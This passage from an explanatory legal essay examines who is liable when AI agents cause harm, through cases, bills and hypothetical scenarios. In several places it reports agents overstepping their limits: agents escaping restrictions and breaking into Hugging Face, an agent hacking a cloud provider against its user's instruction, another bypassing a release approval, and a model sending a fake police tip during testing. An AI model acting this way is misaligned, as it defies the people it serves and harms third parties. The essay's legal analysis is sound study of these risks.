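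The Institute for Law & AI takes no position on whether AI should have rights. It says that imposing duties now would make rights easier to grant later but wouldn't commit anyone to granting them. An opponent of legal personality could reasonably see that as a drawback. Neither reason for waiting affects the dairy, which needs a solvent defendant and can get one through ordinary legislation.

### Three decided cases

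In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

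The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It saw no difference between the chatbot and any other part of the website, and did not expect customers to check one part against another. The phrase "separate legal entity", which Schneier attributes to Air Canada, is the tribunal's summary of what the airline's position amounted to. The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline offered little evidence. Also, the chatbot only gave information, and a human then decided to buy the ticket.

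*Quoine v B2C2* arose from trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in 2017, in which B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin instead of about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a fundamental mistake about the price. A court may undo a contract for such a mistake if the other side knew of it, but B2C2 had traded through a program, which has no state of mind. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal therefore looked at the programmer's state of mind, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin in case market data ran short. The majority found that he had not done so to exploit other people's mistakes, so the contracts stood. It also doubted that the buyers were mistaken about the contracts' terms, rather than about how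 the exchange would work.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

The majority's approach makes sense for the deterministic program in the case, since each of its prices followed from rules that a person had written. But an agent built on a language model may choose a price that no programmer considered. Suppose the café chain's agent orders ten times too much coffee and the roaster's agent accepts. Under the majority's approach, a court would ask what the roaster's programmer had in mind months earlier, which was probably nothing relevant. Under Mance's approach, it would ask whether a sensible sales manager, seeing the order, would have realised it was a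 mistake. That fits AI agents better, but it makes contracts less certain, because a party that regrets a bad bargain can more easily call it an obvious mistake.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. According to Schneier, the court rejected the defences that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. It regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". It is much harder for Google to present itself as a mere carrier when it rewrites other people's words in a summary than when it links to them in an ordinary search result.

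Schneier applies an error rate of about 10% to more than five trillion searches a year and estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That is too high, because not every search produces a summary. Most errors harm nobody, but even a tiny share of the total could mean many claims. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

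In all three cases, the company that tried to avoid the consequences of its software lost, although Quoine was trying to get out of a bargain its exchange had made, not to deny responsibility for an agent. None of the cases involved an agent that broke into a stranger's computer. Moffatt was a customer, B2C2 and Quoine had a contract, and the German case concerned published words, which the law already had rules for.

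### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has a statute that addresses the simplest version of the responsibility gap. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI is broad enough to cover both AI agents and driverless cars.

If the dairy were in California, the café chain could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It would still have several other defences:

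- The agent's act did not cause the loss, for example because the cold store had already failed.
- A reasonable company could not have foreseen this kind of harm.
- Somebody else was partly at fault, such as the provider that left out a check on passwords, or the dairy if it had ignored a warning about the leak.

AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue or relieve the dairy of proving its case. The ban may be narrower in practice than it looks. A company that cannot argue that the agent acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, and might use the same evidence to support either argument. Judges will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability amounts to the banned defence.

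The Future of Life Institute's model bill would similarly bar the defence that a model "acted on its own" or seemed to have intent.

### Lawsuits or new rules in the United States

The Trump administration wants to rely on liability instead of new safety rules. Wright (2026), in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned a House committee on 15 September 2026 against exempting AI companies from liability. He said making creators liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. President Trump has said the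 Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks before it releases a product. The company also usually knows more about those risks than a regulator does. But the threat of a lawsuit works only if the law gives victims a claim. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. The safety commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September does not settle these questions, because a commitment that is "morally binding", as Trump called it, gives victims nothing to enforce.

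The gap is widest in criminal law. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent, and a company whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a computer may have had none. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. A person who knowingly did that could face prosecution. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, argues that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody could be held liable for it today (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His claim is too broad if it includes civil liability, since a victim could still sue a careless company for negligence. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) nevertheless supports using liability to control AI companies and calls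 for three changes to the law.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil law when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already be used against AI companies, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

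Two proposals followed within days. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired the hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley had already sponsored the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin, which would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft, for comment before a formal bill. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she presents it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents.

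The table compares the two proposals with existing hacking law. The details of the Hawley and Murphy bill come from a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

| Law or proposal | Who could be liable | What the company must have known or done |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Whoever accesses or damages a computer without permission | Generally, acted with intent |
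| Hawley and Murphy bill, operators | Whoever runs the agent | Knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking |
| Hawley and Murphy bill, developers | Whoever developed the agent | Knew or should have known that it could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Nothing; reasonable care is no defence |

The Hawley and Murphy bill would amend the hacking law and impose criminal and civil liability. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison. The bill has not become law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, but Hawley's release uses the word "announced".

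The exact wording of Hawley's plan will matter a great deal. Before the announcement, Roll Call described it as liability for reckless design and reckless deployment. A reckless company knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. A "should have known" standard would also cover developers that were unaware of the risk, and criminal law rarely punishes people for that. For operators, a recklessness standard would cover more cases than one requiring knowledge, because a company can deploy an agent recklessly without knowing that the agent will hack anyone. If prosecutors had to prove such knowledge, few operators would face much risk of conviction.

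OpenAI was both developer and operator when its agents broke into Hugging Face. If this happened again, a prosecutor using existing law would have trouble showing that the company intended the break-in. The bill's test for operators might not be met either, since the staff who saw warnings in May and June knew agents had escaped some restrictions, but not that they would attack another company. The test for developers looks much easier to meet. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it knew they might be able to. The argument would be about whether its sandbox and monitoring were reasonable precautions. Under the CLAIM Act draft, even good precautions would not be a defence.

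The draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would help the dairy, which has no contract with anyone in the chain and no way to investigate how the model was trained. But placing liability on developers alone could be unfair when an operator caused most of the risk, for instance by switching off approvals and giving the agent every password it asked for.

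Pearson (2026) argues that end users of AI should be protected from negligence claims because the models are too complex and unpredictable for them to understand. This is persuasive for someone who asks an assistant to book a holiday, but less so for a company that chooses an agent's permissions and profits from running it without supervision. Protecting such a company completely would remove one of its reasons to be careful.

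The Future of Life Institute's model bill would let victims hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. The dairy could then collect its €8,000 from whichever company was easiest to sue, and the companies would divide the cost afterwards according to how much each contributed to the harm. The bill would also void contracts in which the largest developers pass their liability on to other businesses. Without such a rule, a developer could lose in court and then recover the money from the café chain under terms the chain had no power to negotiate.

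Congress has not chosen between these approaches. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2 December 2026), Rossini still found essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

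## Liability for carelessness

In common law countries such as Britain, Singapore and the United States, a victim who has no contract with any company behind an agent usually has to sue in negligence. The dairy whose milk spoiled is in that position. To recover its €8,000 from the café chain, it would have to prove five things:

- Duty: the chain owed the dairy reasonable care. Courts ask whether the chain could foresee harming someone like the dairy, and often whether the two were closely enough connected.
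- Breach: the chain did less than a reasonable company in its position would have done, for instance by giving the agent unrestricted internet access.
- Causation: with proper care, the milk would probably not have spoiled.
- Remoteness: the loss is of a type that the chain could reasonably have foreseen.
- Damage: the dairy suffered a loss that the law compensates, and can prove how much.

The dairy gets nothing unless it proves all of these. Breach is often the hardest to predict, because a company can't tell from the phrase "reasonable care" which safeguards to buy.

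### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to make reasonable care more precise comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Few precautions prevent all harm, so the useful figure for P is how much the precaution reduces the probability.

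Suppose the provider of the café chain's agent has 500 customers. For €30,000 a year, it could add a check that stops the agent from using any password nobody gave it. Without the check, each customer's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of breaking into someone's network, at an average loss of €100,000. The check would stop 80% of the break-ins, so it would prevent an expected loss of

500 × 0.001 × 0.80 × €100,000 = €40,000 a year.

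That is more than the check costs, so the provider is careless if it leaves it out. Building the same check by itself would also cost the café chain €30,000 but would prevent an expected loss of only €80, so under the formula the chain is not careless if it doesn't build one.

The check leaves an expected loss of €10,000 a year. A second safeguard might halve that loss, saving €5,000 a year, but it would save less if it tended to miss the same break-ins as the first. The provider could reasonably decline to pay €15,000 for it, even though a dairy might one day suffer a break-in that it would have stopped.

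These results depend on numbers that nobody has. If the chance of a break-in were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the first check would prevent only €20,000 of loss and the provider could leave it out. Courts mostly weigh the same considerations without doing the arithmetic.

The formula also leaves out the fact that the provider pays for the check while strangers bear the losses. Harms without a price, such as the exposure of someone's diagnosis, tend to count for little. A one-in-a-million chance of a €100 billion disaster has the same weight as a certain loss of €100,000, although no provider could pay for the disaster. The formula tests one safeguard at a time, not whether the company should offer such an agent at all, which is one reason some lawyers prefer strict liability.

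In practice, the claimant has to name the missing precaution. An article in the magazine Noema argues, slightly too pessimistically, that AI developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions that would demonstrably have prevented the injury. On that view, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that their guardrails were weak. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners liable for sailing without working radios, although most tugs had none, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The dairy would still need an expert to show that an unusual safeguard existed and was worth its cost, and the expert's fee might exceed the value of the milk.

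### Alice and the midnight booking

IMDA's working group applied negligence to a harder case. Alice uses a computer-use agent, sold by Company Y, as a personal assistant. She lets it read a document hosted by cloud provider Z that contains her phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document and hacks into Z's servers to get it. The attack prolongs Z's outage and makes other people's documents public, and some of those people later lose money to identity thieves. According to the agent's written reasoning, it regarded the hack as high-impact and would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

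A member of the group described a real case that makes the story more plausible. An agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way to release the fix without him.

Z and the strangers would first have difficulty establishing a duty of care. The group generally agreed that everyone in the chain could foresee that carelessness might cause damage. But Singapore's courts also require proximity, a sufficiently close and direct relationship, and Y has no relationship with people who happen to store files with Z. A duty to them could amount to a duty to the whole world. However, companies sell these agents for use at scale and keep updating them, and some members thought that having control over an agent makes a company's relationship with potential victims closer.

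A large number of possible victims should not defeat the claim by itself, since drivers owe a duty of care to every pedestrian they might hit. But Z and the strangers mainly lost money rather than suffering physical injury, and many courts are wary of open-ended liability for pure economic loss. Singapore uses the same test for physical injury and pure economic loss, so the claimants may have a slightly better chance there than elsewhere.

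If a duty exists, the next question is whether anyone fell short of it. The group started from what each party controlled.

| Party | What reasonable care might include | Why the party may have done enough |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclosing how reliably it asks for confirmation | Current training cannot make a model obey every time |
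| Tool maker | Browser software that works and is secure; perhaps blocking sites known to be harmful | The software correctly carried out the clicks that the agent chose |
| Company Y | Testing for disobedience and unsafe acts; approval features; warnings | It warned users about unexpected actions, and its tests may have found nothing like this |
| Alice | Clear limits and some monitoring | She repeated her limits with every task, and few people would sit up to watch an assistant |
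| Cloud provider Z | Good security; perhaps measures to keep agents out | It met the industry standard |

For Alice, the group proposed the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", since Y sells the assistant to the general public. Constant monitoring would be a heavy burden and would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. If Z's security was poor, Z could recover less for its own losses and could also be liable to the strangers whose documents it failed to protect.

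Members disagreed about how much responsibility the model developer should bear. Some would expect it to address only general risks, such as invented facts and data leaks, because it cannot anticipate every use of its model. Others thought it should bear more responsibility because it controls the model's basic behaviour.

Y seems the most exposed to liability. Alice's rule was only text in a prompt, like the instruction that Replit's agent ignored, and Y could have made its software enforce a pause. Y would answer that it cannot list every dangerous step in advance, and that an assistant that stops whenever it is in doubt is of little use at midnight. The group found it hard to say how much caution is reasonable.

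Y's terms of use make Alice responsible for everything the agent does. The group worried that the user could end up bearing all the risk if every company in the chain relied on a disclaimer like this, although Singapore and other countries restrict unfair terms. Disclaimers may also affect whether a court finds a duty of care. But it would be odd if terms between Y and Alice could defeat the claims of strangers who never saw them.

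### What written reasoning can prove

Even a careless defendant is not liable if the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a court decides that Alice's instructions were too vague. According to the agent's reasoning, it understood what she wanted and disregarded it, so clearer instructions might have made no difference. The agent's reasoning could also be evidence against Y, because if the model could tell that the step was high-impact, a pause triggered by that judgement might have prevented the hack.

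Like any chain of thought, though, this text does not directly record the computation behind the action, so it is fairly good evidence that the agent had processed Alice's instruction but much weaker evidence of why it disobeyed. IMDA notes that a more reliable explanation might require studying the model's internal workings, which would complicate proof further.

Experiments may help more. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's commentary on a British legal statement about AI harms, mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. For example, an expert could recreate the midnight booking and run each version 2,000 times.

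| Version | Break-ins in 2,000 runs |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 60 |
| With clearer instructions from Alice | 50 |
| With a pause enforced by Y's software | 20 |

The chance that a missing safeguard caused this particular break-in is the share of break-ins that the safeguard would have prevented:

- Clearer instructions: (60 − 50) / 60 ≈ 17%
- An enforced pause: (60 − 20) / 60 ≈ 67%

Civil courts require proof that a failure more likely than not caused the harm, and only the missing pause meets that standard. In general, the absence of a safeguard counts as a cause only if the safeguard would have cut the rate of harm by more than half.

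The calculation assumes that a safeguard prevents some break-ins and never causes new ones. It also requires the same model version, settings and tools, and a convincing copy of Z's servers. If Y has retired the model or kept no record of the settings, the experiment may be impossible. A court may also hesitate to decide a single case using averages.

### Foreseeing the risk, the type and the manner of harm

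Companies often say that nobody could have foreseen what their agent did. Whether this helps them depends on what they failed to foresee. Duty depends on whether some harm was foreseeable, and remoteness depends on whether the type of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, was foreseeable. How the harm came about generally doesn't need to have been foreseeable.

In the 1963 British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, for example, workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The workers' employer was liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, even if an explosion was not.

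Likewise, Y need not have foreseen that its assistant would attack a cloud provider at midnight. But whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. "Financial loss" is plainly foreseeable from an assistant that holds a credit card, and so is "exposure of private documents", at least if they belong to Alice. "Losses to strangers from an attack on a cloud service" is much less obviously foreseeable. IMDA's paper says that the hack was arguably an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" from everyday errands.

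Another of the group's examples has the same problem. A company that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it should foresee financial losses, if only from bad trades. On that view, the theft is just an unexpected way of causing a foreseeable type of harm. But the losses a trading company expects are mostly its own, and it isn't obvious that other people's losses from theft are the same type of harm.

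Some members argued more broadly that companies should be responsible for the consequences of what their agents do. Everyone in the industry knows that agents behave unpredictably, they said, so the unpredictability is itself foreseeable. Companies also choose how much autonomy to allow, for example when they give an agent a web browser.

The reply is that if "something unexpected may happen" were enough, every harm would be foreseeable and remoteness would no longer limit liability. The paper concludes that foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless the claimant can point to a defined type of harm.

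The reply is legally correct, but each documented incident weakens it. The group finished its discussions in May 2026, before the intrusions at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal made a break-in much easier to foresee. Courts judge whether a harm was foreseeable when the carelessness occurred, so the first victims of a new kind of failure have the weakest claims, while later victims can cite the earlier incidents to strengthen theirs.

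Each stranger also has to prove that her loss came from this leak, because identity thieves may have obtained the same details from an older leak at another company. Z has to separate the downtime the attack caused from the maintenance it had already scheduled.

The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care. In that case, Z and the strangers would recover nothing in negligence. Most members still thought that contract and negligence could deal with many cases involving agents. Some saw the problem of proof as an ordinary difficulty that courts would solve gradually, while others thought that agents were fundamentally different.

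### The UK legal statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final legal statement on non-deliberate harm from AI. Its main conclusion is that English law can already handle most harm from AI, usually through contract or, where no contract applies, through negligence. The statement does not bind courts, but judges and lawyers are likely to consult it because few cases about AI harm have reached the courts.

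According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a provider whose product has one narrow purpose is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. For example, the maker of software that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that its errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to notice. Whittaker considers a model developer usually unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model.

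By contrast, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considers it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable when AI causes harm by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much also depends on how closely someone supervised the system, or should have. These positions are hard to reconcile when a developer's general-purpose model powers an autonomous agent. Alice's assistant could be used for almost anything, which favours the developer, but it also acted alone, which makes the developer more likely to be liable.

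The taskforce also considered whether an agent's own choice could break the link between a company's carelessness and the harm. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that the taskforce compares AI to a child. If an adult carelessly lets a child cause damage, the child's decision usually doesn't excuse the adult, even if the child acted deliberately. A child is a better comparison for Alice's assistant than the burglar who climbs a builder's ladder, because a burglar can be held responsible himself.

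The taskforce compares a developer whose system people deliberately misuse to a knife manufacturer, which is not normally liable for stabbings. The developer would be liable only in rare cases, such as when it releases an obviously dangerous system without suitable safeguards. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife. The firm also notes that a provider that sends out updates to fix dangers may be more likely to owe a duty of care, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to fix less. This incentive is probably weak, because a provider that stops fixing known dangers risks more accidents and would look careless if a court found a duty anyway.

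### Professionals who use AI, or don't

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals must meet the standard of a competent member of their profession. The taskforce expects them to check a system before relying on it, understand it well enough for the task and review its output. A lawyer who puts a client's secrets into an insecure system is likely to be in breach of duty. Telling the client about the AI does not excuse careless use of it.

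Some organisations owe duties that they cannot pass on to a supplier. If a hospital trust's diagnostic software misses a tumour because of a defect, the trust may have to compensate the patient even though it took every reasonable step. It can then seek a contribution from the software's developer. This suits patients, who can sue the hospital they know and don't have to pursue the supplier themselves.

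The statement drew the most attention for suggesting that professionals can be negligent by not using AI. Its examples are a solicitor who fails to suggest AI tools for reviewing a very large set of documents and a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the earlier draft, calls the radiologist example overly simple. It argues that failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent, and that a tool becomes the required standard only after large studies have shown its benefit and clinical guidelines recommend it.

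The association's account fits how medical negligence normally works. It also means the duty to use AI will arise at different times in different professions, perhaps late in those that publish few guidelines. For autonomous agents, this duty could conflict with the duty to supervise them. A firm that adopts an agent because its competitors have still needs people who can check the agent's work.

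### Proving causation in England

English courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The taskforce thinks this test will usually work for AI, and describes other approaches for cases where it doesn't.

| Problem | What a court may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to keep records it should have kept | Treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically | The claimant still needs some evidence |
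| Science cannot show which exposure caused the harm | Accept that the carelessness materially increased the risk | Courts have used this only for personal injury |
| Several careless parties together caused the harm | Accept that each materially contributed | Someone must have been careless |

The generous treatment of evidence comes from a 2010 case about a ship's crew member who lost his hearing. His employer should have measured the noise on board but never did, and the court would not let it benefit from the missing evidence. If Y ought to have logged its agent's actions but didn't, the strangers could make the same argument. This gives companies a reason to keep logs even when those records might be used against them.

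The second approach comes from *Fairchild* (2002). Workers had developed a fatal cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could establish whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords allowed them to recover damages from employers that had increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that courts might adopt a similar solution for AI because it is opaque. As the rule stands, it could help a patient injured by an agent, but it would probably not help Z recover money lost to an outage.

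### Whether existing law is enough

The taskforce's confidence has met several objections. Injury lawyers worry mainly about cost. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers points out that nobody knows whether judges will relax the rules on causation for AI, so a law firm that takes such a case runs a very large risk, and injured people may struggle to find a firm willing to represent them. The association also feared that courts might treat behaviour a system has newly learned as breaking the chain of causation, which would leave a "justice gap". The analogy with children partly addresses that fear, but no court has yet adopted it for AI.

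The chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, made a similar point while the statement was still a draft. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) quotes him saying that "it needs to be easier" to prove what caused harm from AI.

Other critics doubt that the law covers the right cases. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned in July 2025 of situations in which "no natural or legal person is liable", as PPC Land reports. A study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found that the law offers "no meaningful protection" against harm from advanced AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). The law firm Wiggin explains that the study examined scenarios under privacy, consumer, contract and human rights law, and concluded that some cases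 would not be covered by any of them. The taskforce left out data protection, so the two studies covered partly different areas of law.

Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the gap in proving causation is more theoretical than real, because courts overcame it in the asbestos cases. He also conceded that the law might stay uncertain until courts decide cases on it. But the asbestos workers won only after taking their cases to the country's highest court, which few people would do over a leaked document or €8,000 of milk.

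Much of the disagreement is about what "enough" means. The taskforce describes the law as it is, and Lavy said that the drafters deliberately avoided saying what it should be. They make a good case that a judge would know how to decide a claim about AI. But victims may be unable to afford to bring one, and they may lose if everyone was careful. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the statement as saying that in most cases where nobody is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means that Alice's strangers would bear the harm themselves.

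The taskforce is also less certain about more autonomous systems. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for these systems without developing the law further.

### A safe harbour in Illinois

Companies have the opposite worry, that a court will decide after an accident that their precautions were not good enough. A safe harbour can remove some of that uncertainty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have created one for the largest disasters. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2026.

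The bill applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. It protects their developers from liability for a "critical harm", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

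To qualify, a developer must meet three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It published a report on its safety assessments when it released the model.

A developer can skip the two publications if it reasonably expects a model not to differ materially in capability or risk from one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol can also comply by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The Act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

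OpenAI supported the bill. According to a Wired report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), this was a change of strategy, since the company had previously focused on opposing bills that would make developers liable. OpenAI said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

Gabriel Weil told Fortune (2026) that the bill was "pretty indefensible", because developers would get nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little. Another critic told Fortune that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had caused such harm intentionally.

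The bill's text supports much of this criticism. Each developer writes its own protocol, and the bill requires a summary of the protocol's tests and thresholds but sets no minimum standard for either. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model, but the developer has to follow the protocol only until release. A developer that ignored warning signs after release through mere carelessness could therefore keep its protection.

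The threshold also means that 99 people seriously injured by a careless developer's model could sue for negligence, but 100 could not if the developer had met the safe harbour's conditions. This safe harbour would therefore be most valuable to developers whose carelessness had caused the greatest damage, whereas safe harbours normally give companies a reason to be more careful.

A better design would have an independent body set the standard and check whether companies meet it. The design could also protect companies from fines or punitive damages while still letting victims recover compensation, much as the American reporting scheme protects pilots only from the regulator's penalties.

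SB 3444 appears to have stalled. PPC Land reported a committee deadline of 24 April 2026, but the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) is the bill's move to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on 18 February.

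## Liability for a defective product

A victim who sues in negligence has to show that a company was careless. Under product liability, she can instead show that its product was defective, broadly meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed her. The maker may then have to pay even if its engineers took every reasonable precaution.

Suppose a Californian system provider sells a household assistant, an agent that runs on another company's model. It operates appliances, sorts files and manages bookings. Three customers give it the vague instruction to "clean up", and each time it takes a drastic step without asking first. In a Munich flat, it starts the oven's high-temperature cleaning cycle with a wooden board inside, and the fire burns Mira, a dinner guest. On Jonas's laptop, it deletes his family photos. At a catering company, it cancels wedding bookings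 that would have brought in €12,000 of profit.

### Ways to show a defect

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than the public is entitled to expect. Mira should satisfy this test easily, because people don't expect tidying to start a fire. The test is less useful when people have no settled expectations, for example about how a driverless car should react when a mattress falls off a lorry.

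Many American courts require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. Mira could propose an assistant that asks before it heats anything, though she would probably need an expert to show that this works. Weighing the cost of the change against the risk is much like applying the Hand formula. In principle the court judges the design, not the engineers' conduct, but the result is often the same because a careful engineer would usually have chosen the safer design.

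A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker fails to warn of a risk that users could have avoided. The provider's terms may state that the assistant sometimes takes unexpected actions, but Mira was a guest and never saw them. In any case, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explains in its recitals, or explanatory notes, that a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

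Lawyers also recognise manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, such as a car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake disc. The software equivalent might be a damaged model file on one server.

### When the same product behaves differently each time

The assistant may handle a request safely thousands of times and then start a fire. Every customer uses the same model as Mira's host, so the accident did not come from a bad copy and could have happened to the next customer. A court therefore has to judge the whole range of the assistant's behaviour, for example by comparing how different designs handle the same requests. The figures below are invented.

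| Accidents per 100,000 requests | Original assistant | Asks before using any appliance | Asks only before switching one on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires from an appliance it switched on | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Fires from an appliance it failed to switch off | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 10 | 5 |

An assistant that asks permission before every step prevents 18 fires but causes five others, because it waits for permission to turn off a forgotten hob. Asking only before switching something on is safer than always asking or never asking. If that design is inexpensive and not too annoying, the original design is defective.

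If the provider had sold the safest version and one of the remaining five fires had burned Mira, she would probably lose under the American test because she could not point to a better design. She might still win under the consumer expectations test, because the public may be entitled to expect that a kitchen assistant never starts a fire.

Waymo's figures suggest that its driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but a car that is safer on average might still hit a pedestrian whom any human driver would have seen. Whether the car is defective may depend on whether the court compares it with a human driver, the best rival system or what the public expects of a car in that situation.

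Under European law, judges decide whether a product is defective by considering all the circumstances, including its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and any safety rules that apply. If a product is meant to prevent damage, they also consider its failure to do so, which could matter for companies that sell monitoring software to stop dangerous agents. A court cannot find a product defective solely because someone has since released a better one. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm. The manufacturer therefore cannot use unpredictability as an excuse, but a claimant must still show that the behaviour made the product unsafe.

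### Products and companies under the EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the binding rules and replaces a law from 1985. Its original text covered products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, and the old law covered those from before that date, so neither covered products released on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap by applying the directive to products that reach the market, or enter commercial service, after 8 December 2026.

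The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats all software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. This settles a long argument about whether the old law covered software supplied without a physical object. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it may be harder to date an assistant that launched in 2025 and changes every week. The old law would normally apply, unless an update after that date changed the assistant so much that it counted as a new product.

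Several companies could be liable to Mira.

| Company | When Mira can claim from it |
|---|---|
| Provider that built the assistant, or put its brand on it | The assistant is defective |
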